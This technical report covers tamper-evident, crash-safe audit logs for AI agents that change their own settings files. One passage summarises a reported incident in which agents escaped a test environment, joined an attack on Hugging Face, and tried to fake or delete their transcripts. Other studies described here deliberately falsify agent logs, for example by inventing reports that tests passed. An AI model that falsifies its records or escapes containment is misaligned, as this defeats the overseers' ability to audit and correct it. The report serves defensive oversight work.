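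A Merkle tree, the structure that fs-verity builds over the blocks of a file, makes this much smaller. For the three entries above, the program hashes each record to get l₁, l₂ and l₃. It then hashes l₁ and l₂ together, and hashes that result with l₃ to get a single digest, the root:

root = N(N(l₁, l₂), l₃)

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the operator sends the auditor the entry together with l₁ and l₃. The auditor hashes the entry to get l₂, combines it with l₁ and then with l₃, and compares the result with the root. The auditor never sees entries 1 and 3, which helps if they are confidential.

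Each additional level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so twenty levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. A proof for a log of a million entries therefore needs at most 20 digests of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. The function N has to differ from the one that hashes records, for example by adding a different byte to the start of its input. Otherwise someone could present a pair of digests as a record.

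A proof of similar length shows that today's log begins with exactly the entries it had last month. Seyedkazemi Ardebili credits Crosby and Wallach with an efficient tree for both kinds of proof. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates, applies the same idea across the internet.

*Agent Flight Recorder* reports that, in its tests, a hash tree also caught the alterations to the final event that the plain chain had missed. The program committed to the digests of all the events in a batch when it closed the batch, so an altered final event no longer matched the commitment.

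A single agent rarely needs a tree, because recomputing its chain is fast. Based on Sharif's figures for encoding and hashing, a chain with one entry for each of Hope's 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself would take about a sixth of a second to recompute. Fernandez left trees out for a similar reason, but suggests them for logs spread over several machines. They also make sense when many agents share a log or outsiders want to check single entries.

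### Signed envelopes and a proposed standard

Developers can use an existing signed format, DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), which specifies how to sign any sequence of bytes together with a label for its type. According to the *DSSE Protocol* (2024), the signature covers a version marker, the length of the type, the type, the length of the content and the content. The lengths prevent the confusion between parts described above. DSSE doesn't need canonical JSON because it signs the exact bytes and stores them in encoded form in the envelope.

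The verifier checks the signature, then the type, before parsing the content. The application has to receive the same bytes that the verifier checked. An envelope can hold several signatures, so a harness could require two of three approvers to sign. The envelope can also name the key that made a signature, but DSSE doesn't protect this name, so a verifier may use it only to decide which trusted key to try first.

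An encoding mistake can let altered data pass a signature check. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-48758* describes a flaw in sigstore-js, a JavaScript signing library, which converted the text to bytes with the wrong character encoding. An attacker could change the type label after signing without invalidating the signature. Version 3.2.1 fixed the conversion.

DSSE leaves the format of the content open, but in-toto, a framework for recording how software was made, defines one. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* requires a list of subjects, each with a digest, and a field that identifies the format of the rest, called the predicate. For the timeout change, the subjects would be config.json with digest c60 and rules.md with digest r-new. The predicate would hold the old digests, the approval, the verdict and the other fields of the audit envelope. It would also have to include the sequence number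 and the previous record's digest, because neither DSSE nor in-toto links one record to the next.

Sharif's draft specifies the chain. It is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The version of 19 August 2026 is a work in progress, not a standard, and expires in February 2027. Each record has twelve required fields, including the time, the agent and its version, the session, the type of action, the outcome and the previous record's hash. Programs have to encode records with JCS and hash them with SHA-256. Signatures are optional.

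Each record stores only the previous record's hash, so the last record in a session is unprotected unless it is signed. In the basic procedure, the agent signs it with its own key, so a hijacked agent could sign false records. For agents with a verified identity, the draft recommends that a separate component write the log and sign it with that component's key.

The draft barely covers changes to an agent's own files. It has an event called "configuration_change", with optional fields for the old state, the new state and the trigger, but none for file digests, a snapshot or the gate's checks. A developer can add these to the record's free-form details, which other programs are supposed to preserve. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the draft also requires a record of the decision before any configuration update, and another record should follow the update, so the timeout change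 would produce two entries instead of one.

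## What a valid chain proves and what it leaves open

When the verifier finds no break, the entries are consistent with one another in the order given. The log may still be missing its latest entries. Its owner may have rewritten all of it, or may have given another reader a different version. The entries may also have been false when the harness wrote them.

### Missing entries at the end

In the example log, entry 1 records the removal of a folder, entry 2 the raising of the limit and entry 3 the restoring of the old files. Suppose someone deletes entries 2 and 3. Entry 1 still verifies, because every opening part of a valid chain is also a valid chain. Comparing the log with the files doesn't reveal the deletion either. The user put the old versions back, so config.json has the digest listed in entry 1, and nothing shows that the agent ever changed it.

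The remedy in *BioFirewall* is to keep the latest digest and the number of entries somewhere outside the log. Together they form a checkpoint, here the number 3 and the digest h₃. A reader who holds one can add this test to the verifier from the previous section:

```python
def agrees_with(rows, count, digest):      # one saved checkpoint
    return (first_break(rows) is None
            and len(rows) >= count
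            and rows[count - 1]["digest"] == digest)
```

The shortened log fails because it has only one entry, and the function requires at least three. The function checks entry 3, not the last entry, so a log with entries added later still passes.

A checkpoint doesn't protect entries written after it. If the reader's latest checkpoint dates from entry 1, the deletion passes this test too. The log writer should flush each entry to disk before sending its checkpoint. Otherwise a power cut could destroy entry 3 after its checkpoint has left the machine, and the log would look truncated although nobody had tampered with it.

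### A rewritten log

If a chain uses a secret key, only people who hold the key can rewrite it without detection, but they may be the ones under suspicion. Kodathala accepts that someone with full access could rewrite aiAuthZ's whole log, and that only an outside copy of the latest digest could expose the change. The aiAuthZ gateway lets operators fetch that digest and store it elsewhere. *BioFirewall* also has a function for publishing its digest, but users have to provide the outside storage.

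A mismatch with the checkpoint doesn't reveal what the rewritten entry used to contain, so recovering the original also requires a copy of the log on another machine. Several checkpoints help locate the change. If the checkpoint for entry 1 matches and the one for entry 3 doesn't, the change is in entry 2 or 3.

An incident in 2026 shows that agents themselves may try to alter the record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) summarises the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated internal cybersecurity test and reached other companies' systems. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls.

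### Different histories for different readers

Suppose a company runs the agent for a customer, and the two disagree about who asked for the longer limit. The company could keep two logs that share entry 1 and both pass verification. In the customer's copy, entry 2 names the agent as the source of the request, and in the auditor's copy it names the customer.

A company can fork its log and show different versions to different readers. As long as each reader always sees the same version, they can collect checkpoints for months without finding a mismatch. Readers discover the fork only if they compare their checkpoints with each other's at the same entry count. People who run an agent for themselves can mostly ignore this problem, because nobody else reads the log.

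### Where to keep the checkpoint

A checkpoint becomes an anchor when someone stores it where the log writer can't alter it. The simplest way is to send it to another person or machine, for example in a daily email to the user.

Write-once storage, which cloud providers offer as "object lock", prevents files from being overwritten or deleted before a set date. An intruder can't remove an old checkpoint from it but may be able to add a new one that matches a rewritten log. A reader should therefore check the log against every stored checkpoint, not just the latest.

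A timestamp service that follows the internet standard RFC 3161 receives a digest, adds the time and signs both. The signed token proves that the digest existed by then. If someone rewrites the log later, they can get a token for the new version, but it will have the later date. The service doesn't check whether a digest contradicts an earlier one, so a company that keeps two conflicting logs from the start can get valid tokens for both.

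A public append-only log, such as Certificate Transparency, is a Merkle tree that an outside operator maintains and anyone can read. A short consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. For example, if it grows from three entries to four, the two roots in the notation of the previous section are:

old root = N(N(l₁, l₂), l₃)

new root = N(N(l₁, l₂), N(l₃, l₄))

The operator sends N(l₁, l₂), l₃ and l₄, and the reader computes both roots from them. If both match the roots the operator published before and after, the new log contains the old entries unchanged. The operator could still show different trees to different people, so readers have to compare the roots they receive.

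A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, so every reader sees the same anchors. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a small program on a blockchain that stores only four things for each batch of log entries: a 32-byte digest, a link to the previous batch, the sender's address and the time. If one sender submits two digests for the same batch, the first counts and the second is evidence of misconduct.

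| Anchor | Whom the reader relies on | Whether it exposes a fork | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with another person | That person | Only if readers compare copies | Someone has to keep and check the copies |
| Write-once storage | The provider and whoever controls the account | Yes, if all readers check the same store | Nobody can delete mistakes before the set date |
| Timestamp service | The service's clock and signing key | No | One request per checkpoint, and someone has to keep the tokens |
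| Public append-only log | Its operator, and readers who compare roots | Yes, if readers compare roots | Everyone has to agree on the log, and outsiders can see when entries arrive |
| Blockchain | The network staying available | Yes, if readers know the right address | A fee for every anchor |

*Agent Flight Recorder* argues that only the blockchain works for parties who have not agreed in advance on a neutral service. It adds that the reader still has to get the right address from the operator, and that the operator has to hand over the entries because the ledger holds only digests. For audits inside one organisation, it considers a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient. That also seems sufficient for an agent with two settings files, provided the storage account belongs to someone other than the agent's principal.

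Brömme warns against inferring the order of events from a blockchain. Fees or network delays may cause two anchors to arrive in the wrong order, so the order has to come from the sequence numbers in the log.

### What anchors detect, and what they cost

The researchers tested *Agent Flight Recorder* with a program that imitated an agent's tool calls. They compared versions of the recorder, each with one more layer of protection. For the detection test mentioned earlier, they spread eight of the ten positions through the log and put the other two at the end. To test forks, they recorded one history with anchors, recorded a diverging one separately, and compared the second with the anchors of the first. The table shows the number of positions, out of ten, at which each version detected the alteration.

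| Alteration | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | Chain, batches and anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete an event | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Swap events | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fork the history | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

No version raised a false alarm. The Merkle batches caught alterations to the last event, which the chain missed, but only because the simulated attacker didn't change the digests stored for each batch. An intruder who controls the machine could recompute those digests too, so only anchors protect against a full rewrite. The researchers add that detecting a truncated log after such a break-in also requires a copy on another machine.

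The complete recorder used a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain JSON logging. Most of the extra storage holds more detailed records rather than hashes. Preparing and signing an anchor took about 30 milliseconds, once per batch of 100 events.

The fees depend on the network and on how often the recorder anchors. The researchers estimated the fees in the table by measuring the computation for 100 anchors on a test network and multiplying it by assumed prices. The estimates are for 100,000 events at one event per second. A "layer 2" is a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, a large public blockchain.

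| Events per anchor | Longest wait for an anchor | Cost on a layer 2 | Cost on Ethereum itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The time between anchors matters because an intruder can rewrite every entry made since the last anchor without contradicting that anchor. Anchoring more often doesn't make entries written after the break-in trustworthy.

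An agent changes its own files much less often than once per second. Hope, the long-running Ouroboros agent, commits nearly seven changes to itself a day, so a batch of 100 would take about two weeks to fill. Anchoring each change separately would cost about $6 a year at the layer-2 price, so a log of self-changes should have an anchor for every entry.

*Agent Flight Recorder* lets the agent carry on when the blockchain is unavailable, which lengthens the wait. An operator could also delay anchors on purpose, and only someone watching for missing ones would notice. For changes to instructions and settings, the gate could instead hold each change until the outside store confirms the checkpoint. The agent then can't change these two files while that store is down, but this is a minor drawback because they rarely need urgent edits.

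### Entries that were false or missing from the start

Hashes and anchors protect only what the harness wrote. Brömme points out that a compromised system could replace the real event with a harmless one before hashing it, and the anchor would then protect the substitute. In the running example, the harness could record that the user asked for the longer limit, or leave the change out, and every test described so far would still pass.

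Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tried this with aider, an open-source programming agent. They added a hash chain to its log and modified the harness to write a false log while running. In 14 runs, the harness left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph in which the model appeared to report that it had rerun all the tests and they had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

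The same researchers examined 16 open-source agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. None keeps one. Three keep an append-only log that the framework itself writes, and the other 13 have nothing of the kind. A language model read the source code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A second model, from another vendor, also found no such record in any framework, and the two disagreed only about partial credit for one framework. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

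Logs can also lack events even when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the logs, affecting 19 runs. Of the 37 missing calls, 21 were simultaneous calls, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent didn't accept, and two had no clear explanation. Dai and colleagues checked 365 unaltered logs and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

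To test whether a close reader would notice such faults, the researchers took 115 logs and changed one passage in a copy of each by removing, rewording or inventing a message. They refined the changes until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not reliably pick out the altered one. Three models and a human panel then judged logs one at a time.

| Reader | Altered logs recognised | Genuine logs wrongly called altered |
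|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most but also suspected two in five genuine logs, so its suspicion carries little information. In 74% to 91% of runs, the same models correctly named the software fault the agent had worked on, so logs are useful for debugging. But the models overrated their evidence. The share of citations they described as resting on more than the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. An investigator who asks a model whether a log is trustworthy should expect the same overconfidence.

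### A second writer

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues tested a second recorder that runs outside the harness and keeps its own account of the same events. Every harness has to call a model and act on a computer, so they recorded at those two points. A proxy program relayed messages between the harness and the model and stored each request and reply. A monitor recorded each process that started and each file that changed. Both wrote to a separate ledger with its own hash chain, and a timestamp service dated the ledger's latest digest.

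A program then compares the ledger with the harness's log in both directions. A message found only in the ledger was omitted from the log, and a passage found only in the log was invented or reworded. In the 28 runs with the modified aider, this comparison found every missing reply and every invented paragraph.

The most convincing test used new runs with a model from a third vendor, and all the comparison rules were fixed before any of those logs existed. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and never falsely reported an invention or rewording in the 84 genuine logs. It reported omissions in 15 of the genuine logs, all from SWE-agent, and those omissions were real. The program also flagged every log that was paired with the ledger of a different run, so the rules were not too lax to raise an alarm.

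Harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes through the model, such as error messages, so the rules for each log format need a list of exceptions. In an earlier test, the program flagged 37 of 115 genuine logs when it used only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. After they added more, it flagged one.

The researchers also gave a model the rules, the exceptions and the ledger, and asked it to add a fabrication to each of 100 logs without being detected. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. In the other 35, it repeated a sentence the model had produced earlier in the run, and the program accepted them all because it only checked whether the sentence was in the ledger. A stricter rule lets each ledger entry match only one passage in the log. After a small repair, this rule caught all 50 fabrications in the attacker's second round, but it also flagged two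 of 21 genuine Cline logs.

A proxy can't detect a false result if the harness sends the model the same false result it writes in the log. In 14 runs, the researchers set the harness to change any failed test to a pass before the model saw the result. A test failed in 11 of those runs, and the monitor detected the change in all 11 because it had recorded that the test program ended with an error. It raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs. The monitor stores only the exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded or failed, and not the text of the output. It can therefore miss an altered output that the harness never sends to the model, such as the last output of a run. One of the two missed alterations was of this kind.

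The delay was about one millisecond per model call. The ledger has to hold slightly more data than the logs it checks, and the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs. The core program has about 230 lines, plus 15 to 26 for each log format. Running it is harder than writing it, because the harness must be unable to write to the ledger or reach the model by another route. The researchers gave each writer its own database account and blocked every network connection except the one to the proxy. The ledger also puts another copy of the user's conversations in a separate place, which needs its own access limits.

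Whoever runs the ledger could also falsify it. To check for this, the researchers fetched the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the test with the third vendor, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. This check works only if the provider keeps copies, and in later runs with Cline and opencode, another programming agent, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

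For the timeout change, the monitor would record that a process had written to config.json. If the harness left entry 2 out of its log, that write would have no matching entry. The proxy would have stored the model's request to change the limit, so there would be evidence of the request outside the harness's log. But the harness could still forge a message in which the user asks for the change. The proxy would store it like any real message, because the harness writes the text that goes to the model. The user's approval therefore has to reach the gate directly, for example through a sign-in page that the harness doesn't control.

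### Why sealing cannot show that a log is complete

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a general argument that hashes, signatures and anchors can't replace an independent record. The argument starts with a claim to be checked, such as "the user approved every change to config.json and rules.md in November". An auditor can conclude that the records support the claim, contradict it, or are not enough to decide it.

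Suppose the agent made three changes in November, and the user approved each one. In a second scenario, the agent also made a fourth change that nobody approved and the harness didn't log. The auditor receives the same three entries, signatures and anchored checkpoint in both cases, so any rule based only on these records must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is that the records aren't enough to decide whether the user approved every change. Better sealing doesn't change this, because it covers only the entries that the harness submitted.

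This reasoning applies whenever an unapproved action could occur without changing any independent record the auditor reads. It is a proof, so it applies to a real agent only if its assumptions fit that agent.

Zhao assumes that the audited party may leave out actions but never invents them. The modified aider did invent text, so the assumption is too generous to the harness. Without it, the auditor can rely on the sealed log even less, because the harness may also have invented entries. The companion result, that a single unapproved action is enough to contradict a claim, is also weaker, because an action that appears only in the harness's own log may never have happened.

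Another assumption is that the independent writer is accurate and outside the audited party's control. Even an accurate record may not show who acted. Zhao constructs a case in which an agent's signed log lists three emails and the mail server lists four, all from one account that a person also uses. The auditor can't tell whether the agent or the person sent the fourth email. The same problem arises with file changes when the agent runs under the user's account, which is another reason to give the agent a separate principal.

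Finally, the argument assumes that the missing action leaves no trace in independent records. Unlike an email, which leaves the machine, a change to config.json stays in the file. If the harness raises the limit without logging it, the next drift check will find that the file's digest no longer matches the last one in the log. The argument still applies to changes reversed between two checks. An agent could give itself access to a folder, use it and remove the entry ten minutes later, and the file would match the log again.

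The single writing process described earlier can close that gap by also logging each change. If the operating system blocks every other way to write to the files, an unlogged change requires a fault in that process or someone with administrator rights. The log can then support the claim about November. Zhao did not test the method on real agents, and the email case is an invented example, but tests by Dai and colleagues show the same weakness in practice.

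### What the EU AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and must support monitoring by the provider and the organisation that uses the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the logs must also include certain details, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result.

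The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit assessment, which would have applied from 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review explains. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those uses, which Annex III lists, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices and machinery. An ordinary programming agent is probably not high-risk, so the duty wouldn't apply to the example in this report.

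The article explicitly covers one kind of self-change by requiring logs to record events that help to identify a "substantial modification". The Act uses this term for a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A longer timeout would rarely qualify, but a rewrite of the selection rules by an agent that sorts job applications might well.

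Article 12 doesn't mention hashes, signatures, write-once storage or any other protection against tampering. It also doesn't require an independent recorder or a test of whether the log is complete. An ordinary text file that the harness writes and can later edit could satisfy its wording. Zhao adds that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them. Two technical standards on AI logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, were close to completion in September 2026 and may add some of this detail. Until then, a developer who wants the log to hold up in a dispute has to do more than the law's text requires.

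## The complete procedure, with a failure at every step

Even when every safeguard works, a crash can come between switching to version 43 and logging the switch, because they are separate writes. If the writing process switches first, the crash leaves a limit of 60 with no log entry for it. If it logs first, the crash leaves an entry for a change that never took place. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) prove many properties of their harness, but they acknowledge that an action and the record of its result "remain two operations".

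A process that writes the log entry first and then makes the switch can still lose the entry and keep the switch in a power cut. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) notes that ext4 may store the two writes in the other order unless the program calls fsync between them.

A single database transaction could cover both writes if the files and the log were in the same database. But the anchor has to be on another machine, outside the transaction, so there would still be a gap between committing the transaction and updating the anchor.

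### Intent and outcome

Databases handle this with write-ahead logging. Before changing any data, the database writes a description of the change to a log and flushes the log to disk. After a crash, it reads the log and either finishes or undoes each half-done change.

For an agent's files, this means at least two log entries per change. The intent entry comes before the change and lists the old and new versions with their digests, and the outcome entry follows the change. An intent entry without an outcome entry shows a startup program that a change was under way and which files to check. The change had reached config.json if the file hashes to c60, but not if it hashes to c30.

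Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) build a whole agent this way in *LogAct*. Every action the model proposes goes into a durable log. Separate programs vote on it, and another logs a commit or an abort. An executor acts only after a commit, then logs the result. These steps add little delay. In a 30-second test task, model calls took most of the time, and the log grew by about 80 KB, most of it the system prompt.

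Recovery is harder for LogAct than for the two settings files, config.json and rules.md, because LogAct's actions can be any code a model writes, with no known way to reverse them. After a crash, the executor logs that it has restarted and doesn't repeat the interrupted action. The model then proposes steps to inspect and repair the damage, which have to pass the vote like any other action. Balakrishnan and colleagues say they can't guarantee that this ends in a clean state. For the two settings files, comparing digests is enough, and no model is needed.

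### The audit-first rule

*Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for robots that receive new software while in use. Before changing anything, the system builds an undo function with a copy of the old state. It then installs the new version provisionally, with a deadline, and monitors its performance. Finally, it records the outcome as PROMOTED if the new version did well, ROLLED_BACK if it did badly and the undo function worked, or FAILED if the undo function broke down and a person has to step in.

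The rule is called "audit-first" because the record takes precedence over whatever is running, even though the system writes the final record last. If the system can't write PROMOTED, it removes the new version, even if that version was working.

To test the rule, they injected errors at twelve points, 50 times each, into the pipeline and into a copy that skipped the undo step. The final record matched the running version in all 600 trials with the undo step and in 200 of 600 without it. The researchers say much of this difference follows from the design, since the copy lacked the step that restores the old version. In 200 of the 600 successful trials, the undo function itself failed, the new version stayed in place, and the system correctly recorded FAILED.

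All the injected errors were exceptions, which a program can catch. If the operating system kills the process outright, as `kill -9` does on Linux, the undo function is lost with the rest of the process's memory. Qin and colleagues leave that case to a person, but suggest a journal on disk that the system writes before the change and replays at restart. An intent entry can do this job, so the procedure below combines the intent entry from write-ahead logging with the order from the audit-first rule, in which the undo comes first and the verdict last.

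### The full sequence

A process with its own principal carries out the procedure. The agent only sends that process a request with the new content and the version the agent started from. In the steps below, "log" means adding an entry to the hash chain and flushing it to disk before going on.

```
change(request):
 1  take the lock, or refuse the request if another change holds it
    recover()
    old = the version that "current" points to          # 42
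    new = the next unused number                        # 43
    refuse the request if it started from another version than old
 2  log INTENT: old, new, digests before (c30, r-old) and after (c60, r-new)
 3  save a snapshot of old under another principal      # s-42
 4  write both files to the folder for new and flush them
 5  run the gate; log ACCEPTED, or log REJECTED, release the lock and stop
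 6  point "current" to new and flush
 7  hash the files that "current" leads to; they must give c60 and r-new
 8  log ACTIVE, with a deadline one hour away
 9  send the checkpoint to the outside store and wait for confirmation
10  restart the harness and watch it until the deadline
11  log PROMOTED, send the new checkpoint, release the lock

    after an error in any step: recover(), restart the harness, release the lock
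```

REJECTED, PROMOTED, ROLLED_BACK and FAILED are final entries. A change without one is still open.

Sessions can read version 42 throughout, because only writers need the lock. While one change is open, the process rejects others, as Qin and colleagues' system does. Otherwise a second change could build on version 43 and be lost if version 43 is rolled back. With a one-hour deadline, this rule would rarely block another change, since even Hope changes its own code only every three or four hours.

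The ACCEPTED entry in step 5 has to come before the switch. Otherwise, a crash just after step 6 would leave version 43 in use with no evidence of whether the gate had approved it.

Step 9 makes promotion depend on the anchor. If the outside store doesn't respond before the deadline, that counts as an error and the old version is restored. An operator who worries about a break-in during the change can also send a checkpoint before step 6.

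In step 10, the process checks that the harness starts, that the test suite finishes within the new limit and that no command hangs. An hour of these checks would probably not reveal a limit of 60000.

The harness should raise the lowest version number it accepts only after it reads a PROMOTED entry. Version 42 then stays valid during the trial, so the harness won't treat a return to it as an attack that installs an outdated version.

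*BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar trial period in a system that lets an agent revise its harness during a long task. A new harness stays provisional until the agent next asks for a review. If the harness crashes before then, a separate program, the kernel, restores the last confirmed version and starts a review of what went wrong. The trial has no fixed end because the agent decides when to ask, though the initial harness makes it wait at least 30 minutes after each review. That suits a single agent working on a single task, but a deadline is better when other changes have to wait for the trial to finish.

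### A crash after each step

This table shows what the startup routine finds if the machine or the writing process stops just after each step, and what it does.

| Last completed step | Files | Log entries for the change | What the startup routine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lock | 42 in use | None | Nothing, because the operating system has released the lock |
| 2. Intent | 42 in use | INTENT | Logs ROLLED_BACK |
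| 3. Snapshot | 42 in use, s-42 saved | INTENT | Logs ROLLED_BACK |
| 4. Staging | 42 in use, 43 complete but unused | INTENT | Logs ROLLED_BACK, deletes 43 |
| 5. Gate | 42 in use, 43 complete but unused | INTENT, ACCEPTED | Logs ROLLED_BACK, deletes 43 |
| 6. Switch | 43 in use | INTENT, ACCEPTED | Points `current` to 42, logs ROLLED_BACK, deletes 43 |
| 7. Read-back | 43 in use | INTENT, ACCEPTED | The same |
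| 8. Outcome | 43 in use | INTENT, ACCEPTED, ACTIVE | The same |
| 9. Anchor | 43 in use | The same three, with a checkpoint in the outside store | The same |
| 10. Observation | 43 in use | The same three | The same |
| 11. Promotion | 43 in use | The same three and PROMOTED | Keeps 43, sends the last checkpoint if it is missing |

A crash during a step leaves the state as it was before or after that step, plus at most an unfinished folder or a partial last line in the log. The routine cleans up either one.

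The rule behind the table is that every open change is undone, however far it got. A database would often finish such a change, but here version 43 may itself have caused the crash, and finishing the change would then cause another crash at every start. The rule also means that a power cut during the trial hour discards a good change, but the agent can always send the same request again.

### The startup routine

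```
recover():                                   # the caller holds the lock
    check the chain and the stored checkpoints, ignoring a partial last line
    if they don't match, or the last entry is FAILED: alert a person and stop
 a  move a partial last line of the log to a separate file
    x = the change that has an INTENT but no final entry
    if there is one:
 b      if "current" doesn't point to x.old: point it there and flush
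        if the files there don't match the digests before: restore them from s-42
        if they still don't match: log FAILED, alert a person and stop
 c      log ROLLED_BACK
 d  send the latest checkpoint to the outside store
 e  delete version folders that no entry lists as promoted
```

The machine can crash again during this routine, so a second run must be able to finish the first one's work safely. Step b names its target version, so if the first run moves `current` from 43 to 42 and crashes before logging it, the second run finds `current` already at 42 and goes straight to the log entry. If step b said "go back one version" instead, the second run would find the change still open and move `current` to 41, the version that gave the agent access to a folder the user has since removed. If the crash comes after step c, the second run finds no open change and only repeats steps d and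 e, which is harmless.

Few commands are as safe to repeat. In one case from Tan and colleagues, an agent's terminal closed during a long build. The agent then rewrote its harness to open a new terminal without rerunning the interrupted command, which might already have changed some of the project's files.

The same case shows why the startup routine must not depend on the code it repairs. The harness had a function for replacing a lost terminal, but the harness stopped with an error before calling it. This is another example of fate-sharing, so the routine should be a separate program that starts before the harness and reads no settings that the agent can change. If the routine took its time limit from config.json, a "timeout_sec" of 0 could stop it before it repaired that setting. An administrator should update the routine by hand, not through the procedure it supports.

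Code that runs only after a crash tends to be poorly tested, so `change` calls `recover` before every change and after every error. L3M, the harness that Eisenach and colleagues built, goes further and has no separate procedure for resuming after a crash. When it starts, it closes whatever the crashed process left open exactly as it would after an ordinary interruption, and they prove that the result is the same in both cases.

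The lock works only on one machine. If several machines can change the same agent, a process that was paused or cut off from the network may come back after another has taken over and continue its old change. In LogAct, the driver (the program that calls the model) starts by logging an entry that declares itself the current driver. Every reader of the log then ignores proposals from the previous driver that come after that entry, even if the old driver sent them before it detected that it had been replaced.

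### Testing for crashes

*Scalable and Accurate Application-Level Crash-Consistency Testing via Representative Testing* (2025) notes that unit tests miss crash bugs in uncommon execution paths. A developer can reach those paths by adding a test option that makes the writing process kill itself after a chosen step. For each of the eleven steps in `change`, the test should also kill `recover` after each of its five lettered steps. A script can run all 55 combinations, some of which coincide.

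After each run, the test starts the system normally and checks four things:

- `current` points to version 42 or 43, and both files match that version's digests.
- The final entry for the change matches the version in use.
- The chain and the stored checkpoints verify.
- Running `recover` once more changes neither the files nor the log.

Passing these tests doesn't show that the procedure would survive a power cut, because the page cache remains after the process that filled it is killed. A writing process that never called fsync would pass all 55 combinations, since `kill -9` "still allows the OS to politely flush data to disk", according to Jepsen, a project that tests databases.

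Kingsbury (2025), in *NATS 2.12.1*, compared process crashes with simulated power failures on a system that passes messages between programs and is supposed to keep every message it has acknowledged. In that version he saw no loss from process crashes alone, but in one test with simulated power failures the system lost 131,418 of 930,005 acknowledged messages. By default, it acknowledged messages immediately but called fsync only every two minutes.

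Kingsbury simulated the power failures with LazyFS, a file system for testing described in *When Amnesia Strikes* (Ramos, Azevedo and colleagues, 2024). LazyFS sits on top of an ordinary file system and keeps written data in its own cache until the program calls fsync. A command empties that cache, discarding everything the program hadn't flushed, as a power cut could. LazyFS can also store only part of a write, which is useful for producing half-written log entries. In tests of seven widely used data systems, including PostgreSQL and Redis, Ramos and colleagues found eight new bugs.

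To use LazyFS here, the developer puts the version folders and the log on it, kills the writing process at a chosen step, empties the cache and starts the system again. The kill-test scripts need only one extra command, to empty the cache. MongoDB's *Extend WT fault injection testing to support LazyFS* describes the same approach for a database engine, whose developers set out to rerun their existing kill tests on LazyFS. If the writing process never flushes the log, emptying the cache after step 6 leaves version 43 in use with no log entry, a fault the plain kill test misses.

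LazyFS passes changes to names on to the underlying file system, so it can't test whether they reach the disk. LazyFS wouldn't detect a missing flush of the folder after the rename in step 6. The database RocksDB's own tests had the same gap, and RocksDB's *Verifying crash-recovery with lost buffered writes* (2022) lists dropping unflushed folder entries as future work.

A tool that works below the file system can cover this. According to its Lib.rs listing, *outagefs* (2020) records every write to a simulated disk and replays them with some of the unflushed ones left out at random. Its documentation uses replacing a file by rename on ext4 as an example. The listing shows only a first, unstable release, so the tool may need some work. A simpler method is to reset a virtual machine without shutting it down, which discards both unsaved file content and unsaved name changes. The result depends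 on timing, so the test has to run many times.

### The other acceptance tests

| Test | How to run it | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Killed process | Kill `change` after each step, and `recover` after each of its steps | All four checks pass |
| Power loss | The same, with all unflushed writes discarded before the restart | All four checks pass, and no change is in use without an INTENT entry |
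| Two writers | Send two requests based on version 42 at once, one for the limit and one for "log_level" | One succeeds and the other is refused; after the refused session rereads the files and tries again, both settings are there |
| Full disk | Let the disk fill up at each step that writes | Version 42 is in use, and the log has either a final entry or none for this change |
| Altered log entry | Change who requested an old change, then repeat with all later digests recomputed | The chain check finds the first alteration, the stored checkpoints find the second, and the routine stops |
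| Removed log entry | Delete an entry from the middle, then in a fresh copy delete the last two | The same |
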